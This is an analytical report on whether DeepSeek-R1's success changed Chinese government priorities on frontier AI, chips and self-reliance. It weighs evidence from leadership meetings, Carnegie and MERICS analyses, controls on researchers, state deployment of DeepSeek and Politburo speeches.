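# Did DeepSeek's success change Beijing's priorities on frontier AI and self-reliance?

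## DeepSeek's rise and its founder's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a model roughly as capable as o1, which OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had launched in full the month before. The same afternoon DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. Four weeks later he sat in the front row while the president, Xi Jinping, addressed the heads of leading private companies. Analysts have argued ever since over whether DeepSeek's success changed what the government wants from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or only sped up a course Beijing had chosen years earlier.

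### The company and its models

Liang comes from a small city in Guangdong province and studied at Zhejiang University. He made his money in quantitative finance, where computer models decide the trades. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, dates his hedge fund, High-Flyer, to 2015 and reports that it had moved its whole investment strategy to AI by 2017 and at one point managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). DeepSeek followed in July 2023. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, a profile by Zhao (2025) for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates High-Flyer to 2016 and DeepSeek to May 2023. High-Flyer had announced by May that it was building language models, which may explain the earlier date for DeepSeek.

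High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's work. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek*, for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that in late January 2025 the company had still taken no outside funding, so neither the state nor venture capitalists owned a stake when it became famous. Liang's ambitions were nonetheless close to the government's. In interviews that Zhao excerpts, he said that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that many Chinese chips had failed to develop because their makers relied on second-hand information. He concluded that China needed somebody at the technical frontier. Beijing makes a similar case for self-reliance, by which it means an "independent and controllable" supply of AI chips, software and models.

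DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, came out in December 2024. Its designers reduced the computing it needed in two main ways. A "mixture of experts" design sends each piece of text through only a few parts of the network, and multi-head latent attention shrinks the memory the model needs for text it has already processed. DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.5 million, which covers the final run but not the research before it. Geopolitechs called that figure the tip of the iceberg.

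R1 added reasoning, which means that it writes out its working before it answers. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The company published a paper on how to do this without first fine-tuning the model on worked examples. It also released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Within days, Zhao reported, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to top the free iPhone charts in China and the United States.

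Few people in China or abroad had expected this. Schneider and colleagues note that the Chinese AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. R1 came four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, from a company that US export controls should have slowed.

Those controls, in force since October 2022 and revised since, limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The first version blocked sales of Nvidia's A100, which many labs used for training. Nvidia, an American company, then designed a less powerful chip for China, the H800, but a revision in October 2023 blocked that too. Washington also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It was still adding names in November 2026, including a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a Taiwanese news feed. These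 restrictions make computing power scarce in China. At a closed-door session on 26 January 2025, translated by Schneider and colleagues, researchers and investors said DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s from before the ban. They dismissed an American executive's claim that it had 50,000 chips.

In late 2026 DeepSeek is still among China's strongest labs. Its V4.1 Flash model ranked sixth in the world on LiveBench in September, 3% behind the American leader, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). But in May CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had estimated that the earlier V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

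### How Beijing signals its priorities

The Chinese government announces its priorities in a few regular forms, which lower officials use as guidance. Every March, the premier delivers a government work report to the legislature that reviews the past year and sets tasks for the next. Five-Year Plans do the same over a longer period, and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues "opinions" on specific subjects, including one in early January 2025 on how government investment funds should work. The Communist Party's top leaders also hold Politburo study sessions, where they hear and discuss lectures, and officials read the published summaries closely. The April 2025 session was on AI.

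Meetings are a weaker signal than documents and need to be read alongside them. The symposium Liang attended in January 2025 was part of drafting that year's government work report, and a complete draft was already circulating among government departments when he spoke. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium on draft govt work report* (2025) records that Li Qiang consulted the non-Communist parties and the national business federation the next day. Li delivered the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2025) on 5 March.

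Whether DeepSeek changed Beijing's priorities can mean at least four different things:

- Leaders' attention. Did Xi, Li and their colleagues take more notice of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models?
- State money. Did government funds, state-owned companies and state-controlled financial firms put more into those labs?
- Control over labs. Did officials tighten their hold on who owns the labs and on what the labs and their staff may do?
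- Self-reliance. Did Beijing push harder for Chinese chips, software and models?

A government can honour a founder without investing in the company, and it can invest without interfering with the researchers. It can also push for domestic chips for reasons unrelated to any one lab. The meetings of early 2025 are mainly evidence of official attention, though people have also drawn conclusions from them about funding, control of researchers and chip policy.

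### The symposium with Li Qiang, 20 January 2025

By Geopolitechs' account, DeepSeek released R1 around noon and Liang left immediately afterwards for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), an official account in English, names nobody who took part except Li Qiang. The Chinese version, which Geopolitechs translated, lists nine speakers. Liang was the only one from a company that builds large language models. The others included two robotics specialists, a banker, a hospital director, a university's party secretary, an authority on ancient books and an Olympic gymnast. (Sources differ on the ninth, Zhang Hui, whom Geopolitechs takes for a director of the Bank of China and ChinaTalk for an economics dean at Peking University.)

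State television footage shows Liang speaking, but the official accounts do not record what he said. They report that Li Qiang called for a more proactive fiscal policy, a moderately loose monetary policy and new sources of growth through science and technology, and neither account mentions AI.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* nonetheless concluded that policymakers "at the highest level have now officially taken notice", and read the invitation as political recognition of DeepSeek's place in Chinese AI. It expected this recognition to both help and hurt DeepSeek, because a "national champion" gains access to private and state investment and to government contracts, but may also attract scrutiny, including demands for a "golden share", a small state holding that carries special rights over a company's decisions. The article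 left open how regulators felt about open models.

Chinese reactions in the following week mixed pride with sobriety. Schneider and colleagues quote Feng Ji, the founder of a video-game studio, calling DeepSeek an achievement that "shapes our national destiny". The participants in the closed-door session of 26 January were less enthusiastic. They thought R1 had caught up quickly partly because the task was not especially hard, and reckoned that a follower needs about a tenth of the computing power a pioneer does. They did not expect R1 to make future training cheaper. They put the gap with the United States at three to nine months, where outsiders had assumed two years, but thought no company had enough computing power. They also said that sectors in which China had broken through despite American restrictions had become fiercely competitive, and that AI might go the same way.

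ChinaTalk's reading conflicts with the dates. Liang spoke on the day R1 came out, and the app's success and the alarm in Silicon Valley followed over the next week. Li Qiang's staff must have chosen their guests earlier, because of V3 or work before it, so the invitation cannot have been a response to R1's success. It shows that somebody near the premier already thought highly of DeepSeek before most of the world had heard of it.

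An AI company had also been represented at an earlier consultation of this kind, which Li Qiang held on 23 January 2024. Xinhua's *Chinese premier solicits opinions on draft gov't work report* (2024) does not name the guests, but ChinaTalk reports that one was Robin Li, the head of Baidu, a search company that trains its own language model, Ernie. Two months later the premier toured Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, to learn about large language models. He told his hosts to aim at the world's advanced level, according to CGTN (2024). He had therefore been interested in frontier models for at least ten months when R1 appeared. The change in January 2025 was the choice of guest, from the head of an internet giant to the founder of a start-up with no state backing, who avoided publicity.

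### The symposium with Xi Jinping, 17 February 2025

The second meeting, with Xi, came after the DeepSeek shock, so his staff could have invited Liang because of DeepSeek's success. It was also the grander occasion. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) calls it the first of its kind since 2018. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* counts another in July 2020, although executives of state-owned companies and foreign investors also spoke at that one. Business confidence was low at the time of both the 2018 and 2020 meetings, first because of fears that the state was squeezing out private firms and then during the pandemic.

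The organisers invited 31 entrepreneurs, according to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Six of them spoke: the heads of the telecoms company Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang did not speak, and Xinhua's official English account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), does not mention him. But other state media reports confirmed that he attended. Guo (2025), in *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?*, identified him for CGTN in footage from its parent, China Media Group. Yuyuantantian, a social media account of the same group, also named him, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

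Liang's attendance is weak evidence that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy, though RIETI took it as proof. He was one of 31 guests, and the list also included dairy and pig-farming companies. RIETI itself attributes the strong presence of chip, robot and battery companies to two earlier policies: the industrial plan Made in China 2025 and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025. Xi's speech, in the full readout that Geopolitechs translated, dealt with fair access to markets, expensive loans, unpaid bills and arbitrary fines. He asked entrepreneurs for innovation and patriotism, and the readout contains nothing about AI models.

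Investors paid more attention to who attended than to the speech. Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders* reported that Baidu's shares fell 7% in Hong Kong that day after nobody from the company appeared in the pictures, even though Baidu had just announced that it would build DeepSeek's model into its search engine. Baidu's Robin Li had met with the premier thirteen months earlier. Investors concluded that official favour had moved from one AI company to another, which is plausible, but Baidu's absence from television footage is thin evidence.

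### Reading the guest lists

On 13 February 2025, four days before Xi's symposium, the party secretary of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, held a technology meeting with local companies including Unitree and Alibaba's cloud business, but DeepSeek did not attend. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, finds it hard to believe that the province had not invited DeepSeek, and guesses from its absence that the company declined (*Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?*, 2025). The firm suggests, as one possible reason, that provincial officials had little to offer, because Liang's main difficulty was computing power, which depended on how many advanced chips China could make. If that is right, officials wanted the relationship more than DeepSeek did, and a symposium could not provide the help the company needed.

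The other case came a year later, on 19 January 2026, when Li Qiang held his annual consultation again, this time on the draft outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan as well as the work report. One speaker was Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax, an AI start-up that had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange ten days before. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* describes Yan as only the second guest, after Liang, from a foundation-model company, meaning one whose main business is training large general-purpose models. That count leaves out Baidu's Robin Li. Including him, the premier heard from one builder of large models each January: Baidu in 2024, DeepSeek in 2025 and MiniMax in 2026. Three cases are few, and ChinaTalk is the only source for the first, but they look more like a regular place for the industry at the consultation than a special honour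 for DeepSeek.

The Xi meeting is better evidence of leaders' attention than the Li meeting, because it followed R1's success and put Liang on camera beside the founders of much larger companies. It suggests that DeepSeek had become a company the leadership wanted people to see. Whether that attention lasted has to be judged from later events, such as Xi's appearance at the World AI Conference in 2026. The meetings are not evidence of new state money, and DeepSeek's funding rounds came later. They also don't show whether officials meant to control the labs more tightly or change their approach to chips. The meetings therefore cannot confirm ChinaTalk's forecast that recognition would bring both investment and interference.

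## The view that DeepSeek changed Beijing's course

The fullest argument that DeepSeek changed Chinese policy is in a July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its researchers argue that Beijing tightens control over AI when it feels technologically strong and relaxes it when it feels behind. In their view, DeepSeek-R1 mattered because it made the leadership feel strong again. ChinaTalk had expected official recognition to bring DeepSeek both money and interference, and the Carnegie theory gives a general reason to expect the interference.

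### Control and growth since 2017

The paper divides policy since 2017 into four eras. In the "Go-Go Era", officials believed China was catching up, wanted growth, and kept regulation minimal. The State Council published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed for world leadership by 2030, and cities used subsidies to compete for companies. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

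The "Crackdown Era" began in 2020. By then, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party thought the country had largely caught up with the United States. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant's stock market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, became the main authority over AI.

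ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence, just as the economy slowed and Washington restricted chip sales. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration still proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which nobody could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules that July were milder. The second agency to sign them was the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, which showed its growing influence. The Carnegie researchers call the period from ChatGPT's release to R1 the "Catch-Up Era" and the period since R1 the "Crossroads Era".

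| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind | About 6.5% a year | Loose |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Tight |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Looser |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Confident again | Weak | Unsettled |

The researchers argue that technological confidence and the economy rose and fell together in the earlier eras, which made it easy to choose between control and growth. DeepSeek broke this pattern because confidence returned while the economy stayed weak. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Beijing's renewed confidence was now a reason to tighten control, but the weak economy was a reason not to. The researchers therefore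 make no firm forecast, though they find early signs of tightening.

The growth figures fit only part of this theory. Policy was loose in the Go-Go Era, when the economy was growing steadily, and the crackdown started in 2020, the year growth dropped to 2.3%. So confidence and the economy had already diverged before DeepSeek. Confidence alone explains policy in all three earlier eras, and if it is the driver, control should tighten after R1 whatever the economy did. But three eras are a small sample, and the researchers already knew what the policy had been when they drew the boundaries.

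### Evidence that leaders became more confident

The theory also depends on what Chinese leaders believed, which outsiders mostly have to infer. The most direct evidence comes from a press conference in March 2025, where the foreign minister, Wang Yi, dismissed American export controls by saying, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough." Nover quotes this in *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions*, along with Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, who thinks DeepSeek raised confidence in Chinese innovation and convinced policymakers to "push hard on tech advancement now". A foreign minister would probably dismiss export controls anyway, but the remark is consistent with a more confident leadership.

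Thibaut and the Carnegie researchers agree that Beijing is confident but draw different conclusions from this. Thibaut pointed to plans for a national venture capital fund and to permission for unprofitable firms to list on the stock market. These measures help private technology companies, whereas the Carnegie researchers expect a confident Beijing to restrain them. Beijing could do both at once, but then its confidence could be used to explain almost any policy.

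Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* concludes that DeepSeek changed how Chinese leaders view their own capabilities. The Chinese sources it cites are mostly commentators, including Pan Helin, an expert with the industry ministry, and Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times. They celebrated DeepSeek as proof that China could do without American technology. But the article also notes that DeepSeek relied mainly on Nvidia's H800 chips, so its R1 model was poor evidence of self-reliance in hardware.

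As evidence of tightening, the Carnegie Endowment cites March 2025 rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content, which extended a requirement in the deepfake rules that took effect in January 2023. Carnegie also cites a planned digital identity card system, but that concerns the internet as a whole. The treatment of DeepSeek as a company is better evidence of tightening.

### Controls on DeepSeek and other labs

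In March 2025 Osawa and Liu, in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, reported that DeepSeek's executives had placed restrictions on some of the staff who worked on AI research and development. The article appeared in The Information, an American technology publication. The Carnegie Endowment credits it with three reports:

- Officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management.
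- The same officials had told headhunters to stop trying to recruit DeepSeek's staff.
- Some employees had handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets.

The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* cites a different source for the advice against travelling to the United States, a Wall Street Journal report of 1 March 2025. According to that report, the government had advised AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States and other Western countries because they might leak confidential information. The Carnegie researchers use the stronger word "directives". Liang declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which is consistent with such advice, but he may have had other reasons.

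It is unclear who took the passports. Osawa and Liu attributed the restrictions on staff to the company's executives, and The Asia Business Daily named DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* relied on unnamed insiders and left open whether the company or the authorities made the decision. A company with newly famous researchers has its own reasons to keep them away from rivals, so the passport rule alone does not prove that the state tightened its control.

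The screening of investors and the warnings to recruiters are stronger evidence because the reports attribute them to officials. DeepSeek's success is the most likely explanation, since both concerned one company and came to light within two months of R1. But these were provincial officials, and the province may have wanted to protect its most famous start-up from outside buyers and other Chinese cities. The Asia Business Daily also reported that the Chinese government had a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. That would be much more important if true, but the newspaper described it as "known" and did not name a source.

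In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the travel controls had spread to other companies. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, leading researchers at several private AI companies now had to surrender their passports to their employers, again on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets. This was sometimes company policy. The Next Web dates the start of DeepSeek's own controls to 2026, but Osawa and Liu had described them about fourteen months before Bloomberg reported the practice at other labs.

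Given that delay, the controls may have had other causes. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* connects the wider controls with a dispute over Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. Beijing demanded that the companies undo the deal, and Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country while they investigated. The prospect of losing a company and its founders to an American buyer could have led officials to restrict travel even without DeepSeek. The spread of the controls is good evidence that Beijing came to treat leading AI researchers as a security matter, but weaker evidence that R1 was the reason.

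### Old ties or new ones

Some American politicians think DeepSeek was close to the Chinese state all along. In April 2025 the China select committee of the US House of Representatives published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, claiming that the company had ties to the state. This does little to support the view that Beijing changed course, because any close ties that existed before January 2025 cannot be a result of DeepSeek's success.

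The usual reply is that DeepSeek began with little help from the state. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, cites DeepSeek as an example of a private company that took off "with limited state connections or support". An article in The Diplomat gives local government more credit. Hangzhou and its province had offered start-ups cheap land, tax breaks and help with recruiting for years, and DeepSeek's district has tens of thousands of them. But the article gives no example of a subsidy to DeepSeek itself, and these policies predate R1.

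If the reply is right, it supports the view that DeepSeek changed Beijing's course, because officials who had paid little attention to the company began screening its investors soon after it became famous. The earlier the state got involved, the less of its involvement R1's success can explain.

### General AI and deployment as one project

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Johnson (2025) argues that the Party now pursues both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the spread of AI through the economy. He sees these as two parts of one project, whereas many observers had concluded that Beijing cared mainly about practical applications. In his account, deployment brings economic growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives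 China advanced models that no foreign government can withhold.

Johnson's evidence for R1's influence is mainly Xi's speech at the Politburo study session of April 2025, three months after the model's release. Xi had last led such a session on AI in October 2018. In the 2025 speech, he told the leadership to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and called for progress in basic theory and for an independent and controllable system of hardware and software. Johnson reads this as a tacit endorsement of AGI as something China could achieve. He finds the same ambition in an industry ministry meeting in June and in the State Council's August plan for the AI+ initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy.

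But most of the history he describes predates R1. The 2017 plan mentioned general AI as a research subject, and in 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI. The Beijing city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and in May 2023 promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Johnson calls the April 2025 session the culmination of seven years of development. On his account, R1 made an existing goal look attainable rather than giving Beijing a new one.

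Johnson's reading also depends on what "general" means. The industry ministry referred to "general large models", which could simply mean models with many uses, like those behind any chatbot. The phrases he quotes from the AI+ plan concern intelligent agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. None mentions AGI, and he infers that goal from them. Some of his local examples also concern applications, such as the 2023 contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui that rewarded new uses of general AI.

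MERICS agrees that the April session put more emphasis on self-reliance, since earlier official documents had still called for international cooperation. But it attributes the change to American restrictions, which began more than two years before R1.

### The rush to deploy DeepSeek

Chinese officials and state companies began using R1 quickly. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cites a count by the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding, which found that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. The port of Ningbo-Zhoushan reported three weeks after R1's release that it was using the model to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals at its gates. Guangzhou had deployed DeepSeek by 18 February, according to Jiang, Li and Yuan (2025), in *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*. Shenzhen trained its officials that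 month, and on 4 March the Beijing city government introduced an "AI civil servant" to help people register companies. The central government had not announced any deployment by the end of March.

State-owned companies moved just as fast. The chemicals group Sinochem announced on 13 February that it had integrated DeepSeek, and the state newspaper Global Times counted more than 20 centrally controlled companies that had done the same, though its count was incomplete. Li Jiaying (2025) reported in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* that the oil companies Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC had installed private versions by 26 February. Asia Times reported that the regulator of central state companies met with a group of them on 19 February and told them to seize a "strategic window period" for AI. Sinochem had acted six days earlier, so at least some companies did not wait for that instruction.

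These counts come from Chinese state media and one think tank, and they do not measure how much anyone used the systems. Local officials also had political reasons to announce deployments. The Carnegie Endowment compares the rush with what followed the 2017 plan, when local governments and state companies hurried to buy and promote AI to show they could advance the national leadership's priorities.

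In February 2025, SuperCLUE, which benchmarks Chinese and foreign language models, tested 18 public platforms that hosted R1, some free and some paid, and found that many worked badly. According to MERICS, users often faced long waits, and many answers broke off early or never arrived. MERICS describes all 18 platforms as Chinese, but it also reports that two American companies, Perplexity and together.ai, performed best. Finadium's *ChinAI*, which summarizes an English translation of the test, also distinguishes international platforms from Chinese ones, so the group was evidently mixed.

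MERICS attributes the American companies' lead to better access to advanced chips. Jeffrey Ding, who published the translation, suggested that the United States might benefit more from R1 than China, because a country gains from a technology by using it widely and well. The test is limited as evidence about government because it covered public websites a few weeks after the release, when demand was exceptionally high, while the oil companies ran the model on private systems. Thome found no widespread reports of failures in government services by late March.

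### Frontier research or applications

Most of the early uses were modest. In Guiyang, a provincial capital in the south-west, DeepSeek answered questions about city services, supported a telephone hotline and helped dispatch ambulances. A software company in Zhuhai used it to speed up approval of property contracts. These jobs need a good model that is cheap to run, but they do not require China to train the world's best model.

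The rush can also be explained without a change in priorities, if officials already wanted to use AI and R1 gave them a better way to do it. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) points out that the best models had previously been either foreign or closed, so state bodies had found them risky or expensive. R1 was Chinese, and anyone could download it. Some state companies had been using AI before R1 appeared. The pipeline operator PipeChina launched a model with Huawei's cloud business in December 2024 and had deployed it for more than 20 tasks, according to Asia Times.

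Success at deployment may have reduced the number of companies working at the frontier. MERICS reports that the start-up 01.AI stopped training new models after R1 and began selling services based on DeepSeek, while Baichuan, another model developer, turned to medicine. MERICS also found that the state supported chips most heavily and gave much less direct help to models. The main exception was local vouchers for computing power, which typically covered 20% to 50% of a start-up's costs. In MERICS's view, the shortage of chips and the government's own preferences were both pushing companies towards applications.

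Johnson would answer that applications and frontier research strengthen each other. That could be true for a company that sells access to its best model and spends the income on the next one. But a city can download R1 and run it on its own servers without paying DeepSeek. An open-weight model can therefore be widely used without earning its lab any money, and the lab would then have to fund its next frontier model some other way.

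## The view that Beijing kept to its earlier course

Other analysts think R1 changed little. Their best evidence is that, by the time the model came out, the Chinese government already had a national AI plan, three state chip funds, a programme to spread AI through the economy and a new 60-billion-yuan fund for the AI industry. On this view, R1 was a welcome success for an existing policy. Beijing did move faster afterwards, but American export controls may explain that just as well as DeepSeek's success does.

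### What was in place before R1

Beijing began with chips, setting up its "Big Fund" in 2014 to bring together scattered programmes for designing and making them. According to MERICS, the first phase had 139 billion yuan and ran until 2019. The second had 204 billion and was meant for weak points in the supply chain, though both phases spent heavily on front-end manufacturing, in which factories build circuits on silicon wafers. The government announced a third phase of 340 billion yuan in 2024. The fund has had mixed results. It helped build SMIC, the only Chinese company that could make advanced 7-nanometre chips by mid-2025, but the prominent chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup collapsed.

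The State Council issued the national AI plan on 20 July 2017, according to *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Officials have since alternately loosened and tightened control over technology companies, a cycle the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes, but they have kept the plan's ambition to lead the world in AI.

Beijing announced the AI+ initiative ten months before DeepSeek released R1, although the State Council's detailed plan for it appeared only in August 2025. In the government work report of March 2024, the premier promised to "launch an AI Plus initiative", as the official English text in the Fujian provincial government's *New Initiatives* shows. Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) gives the date as 5 March, and China Daily's *每日一词* (2025) confirms that the phrase had not appeared in a work report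 before.

The work report of March 2025 did add a promise to support the wide use of large models. The matching passage a year earlier had referred only to "big data and AI". Li Qiang delivered the report six weeks after R1's release, so DeepSeek could have prompted the addition, though a complete draft was already circulating when Liang spoke at the January symposium, and large models had been a commercial craze in China since 2023.

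The National AI fund also came just before R1. The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm* reports that the authorities approved it on 17 January 2025, three days before R1's release, and Global Trade Alert's *China* gives the same date for its incorporation. Tian (2025), in *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立,拓展新产业空间*, puts its founding on 20 January, the day of the release. Even on the later date, R1 cannot have been the cause, because the money came from the third chip fund and a Shanghai state asset manager, which would have taken more than a day to arrange. DeepSeek-V3 had appeared in December, but that left only a few weeks to set up a fund in response. Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, reported that the industry and finance ministries had set it up together. Their report came in April, when the government publicly confirmed the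 fund, and anyone who first heard of it then could easily have taken it for a response to DeepSeek.

### Why chips got the most support

MERICS's July 2025 analysis divides AI into chips, software frameworks for building models, and models and their applications. MERICS attributes Beijing's heavier support for chips to Washington's ability to block the sale of chips and chipmaking tools. Washington would struggle to withdraw PyTorch and TensorFlow, the leading frameworks, because both are open source. Model developers could also build on published research from around the world. Beijing therefore paid for chips, left frameworks to Huawei and Baidu, and expected model companies to find most of their own money.

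Shenzhen, which had the most generous local voucher scheme for computing power, capped it at 500 million yuan a year for all companies combined. The third chip fund is 680 times as large. The fund is national and meant to last for years, but adjusting for those differences would still leave a very wide gap.

MERICS credits export controls with making self-reliance an urgent goal, and Huawei's history supports this. Washington put the company on its Entity List in 2019 and then barred it from having chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. By 2022, well before DeepSeek was known outside the industry, Huawei had redesigned its main AI chip for production at SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. But the policy predates the controls, since the Big Fund is five years older than Huawei's listing. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, describes the controls as speeding up a decades-old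 quest for chip self-sufficiency, which fits the dates better.

MERICS's findings show that R1 had not quickly overturned Beijing's order of priorities. They cannot rule out a later shift towards models, because six months is a short time to redirect state budgets.

### Xi's two speeches on AI

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Official summaries of both are available in English, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) and Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), so readers can compare what Xi asked for before and after DeepSeek.

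| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What China must control | "Critical and core AI technologies" | High-end chips, foundational software and an "autonomously controllable" system joining them |
| China's standing | Should reach the "front ranks" in theory and attend to its shortcomings | Has made a "comprehensive and systematic leap" but must face disparities |
| Organisation | Stronger planning, with the market driving development | A "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", with companies leading innovation |
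| Risk | Keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "Unprecedented risks"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competition in science and technology | AI as "an international public good"; help for developing countries |

The most concrete new language concerns chips, and American controls explain it better than DeepSeek's success does. Washington had been restricting chips since 2022, and DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips, so its success gave Beijing no reason to think the chip problem was solved. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April session, called the chip passage "a direct response" to the threat of falling behind and to American policy.

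MERICS also attributes the new emphasis to American controls, but its description of the session as a retreat from international cooperation is less convincing. Xi's last paragraph in 2025 was entirely about cooperation, while the 2018 summary has no such passage. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University noted the subject's new prominence and linked it to America's withdrawal from international leadership.

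Neither Xi nor the summary mentioned DeepSeek. It may well have prompted his remark about a "leap" in China's AI strength, but he dated the leap to "recent years" and followed the remark with an instruction to face disparities.

Toner was struck by how little the summary differed from earlier Party messages. It didn't mention large language models, reasoning models or AGI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. This is some evidence against Johnson's view that the same speech tacitly endorsed AGI. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, was closer to Johnson's view. She thought policymakers would accept AGI so long as it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms, but she based this on a broader set of official writing about AI "paradigm shifts".

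Two other contributors disagreed about DeepSeek's effect on strategy. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the speech as reinforcing a "post-DeepSeek moment strategy" of faster adoption and self-sufficiency at every level. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that DeepSeek's success "has not led to a strategic adjustment". She traced the emphasis on applications to principles Xi had set out in 2020, and argued that Beijing hoped to win through adoption rather than a race to AGI. Loke has the stronger argument about goals, because both parts of the strategy Singer described existed before R1. But a short public summary cannot establish that the strategy stayed the same in private, or that officials spent no more on it. Toner was more careful and allowed that Beijing might simply prefer not to discuss the newer subjects with outsiders.

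The stronger warning about risk was also new, and R1 is only one possible reason for it. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found similar monitoring and emergency mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position on safety.

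### The AI+ plan of August 2025

In August, the State Council (2025) published a plan with numerical targets for AI+. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These figures do not refer to AI's share of the economy. Smart devices include connected cars, AI-equipped phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The plan does not define how to measure penetration, and ordinary sales of new phones could bring the country much closer to the target. The plan also calls for integrating AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.

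The State Council devotes one short paragraph of a long document to frontier models. It supports basic theory, new model architectures, better handling of complex tasks and "more efficient model training and inference methods" (inference means running a finished model). Efficiency was DeepSeek's speciality, so this may reflect its influence, but any government whose companies were short of chips would want the same. The section on open-source AI is longer and more specific, and even proposes that universities give students course credit for contributions. DeepSeek's example probably did influence this section, although MERICS points out that Beijing had supported open-source software for years to depend less on foreign companies.

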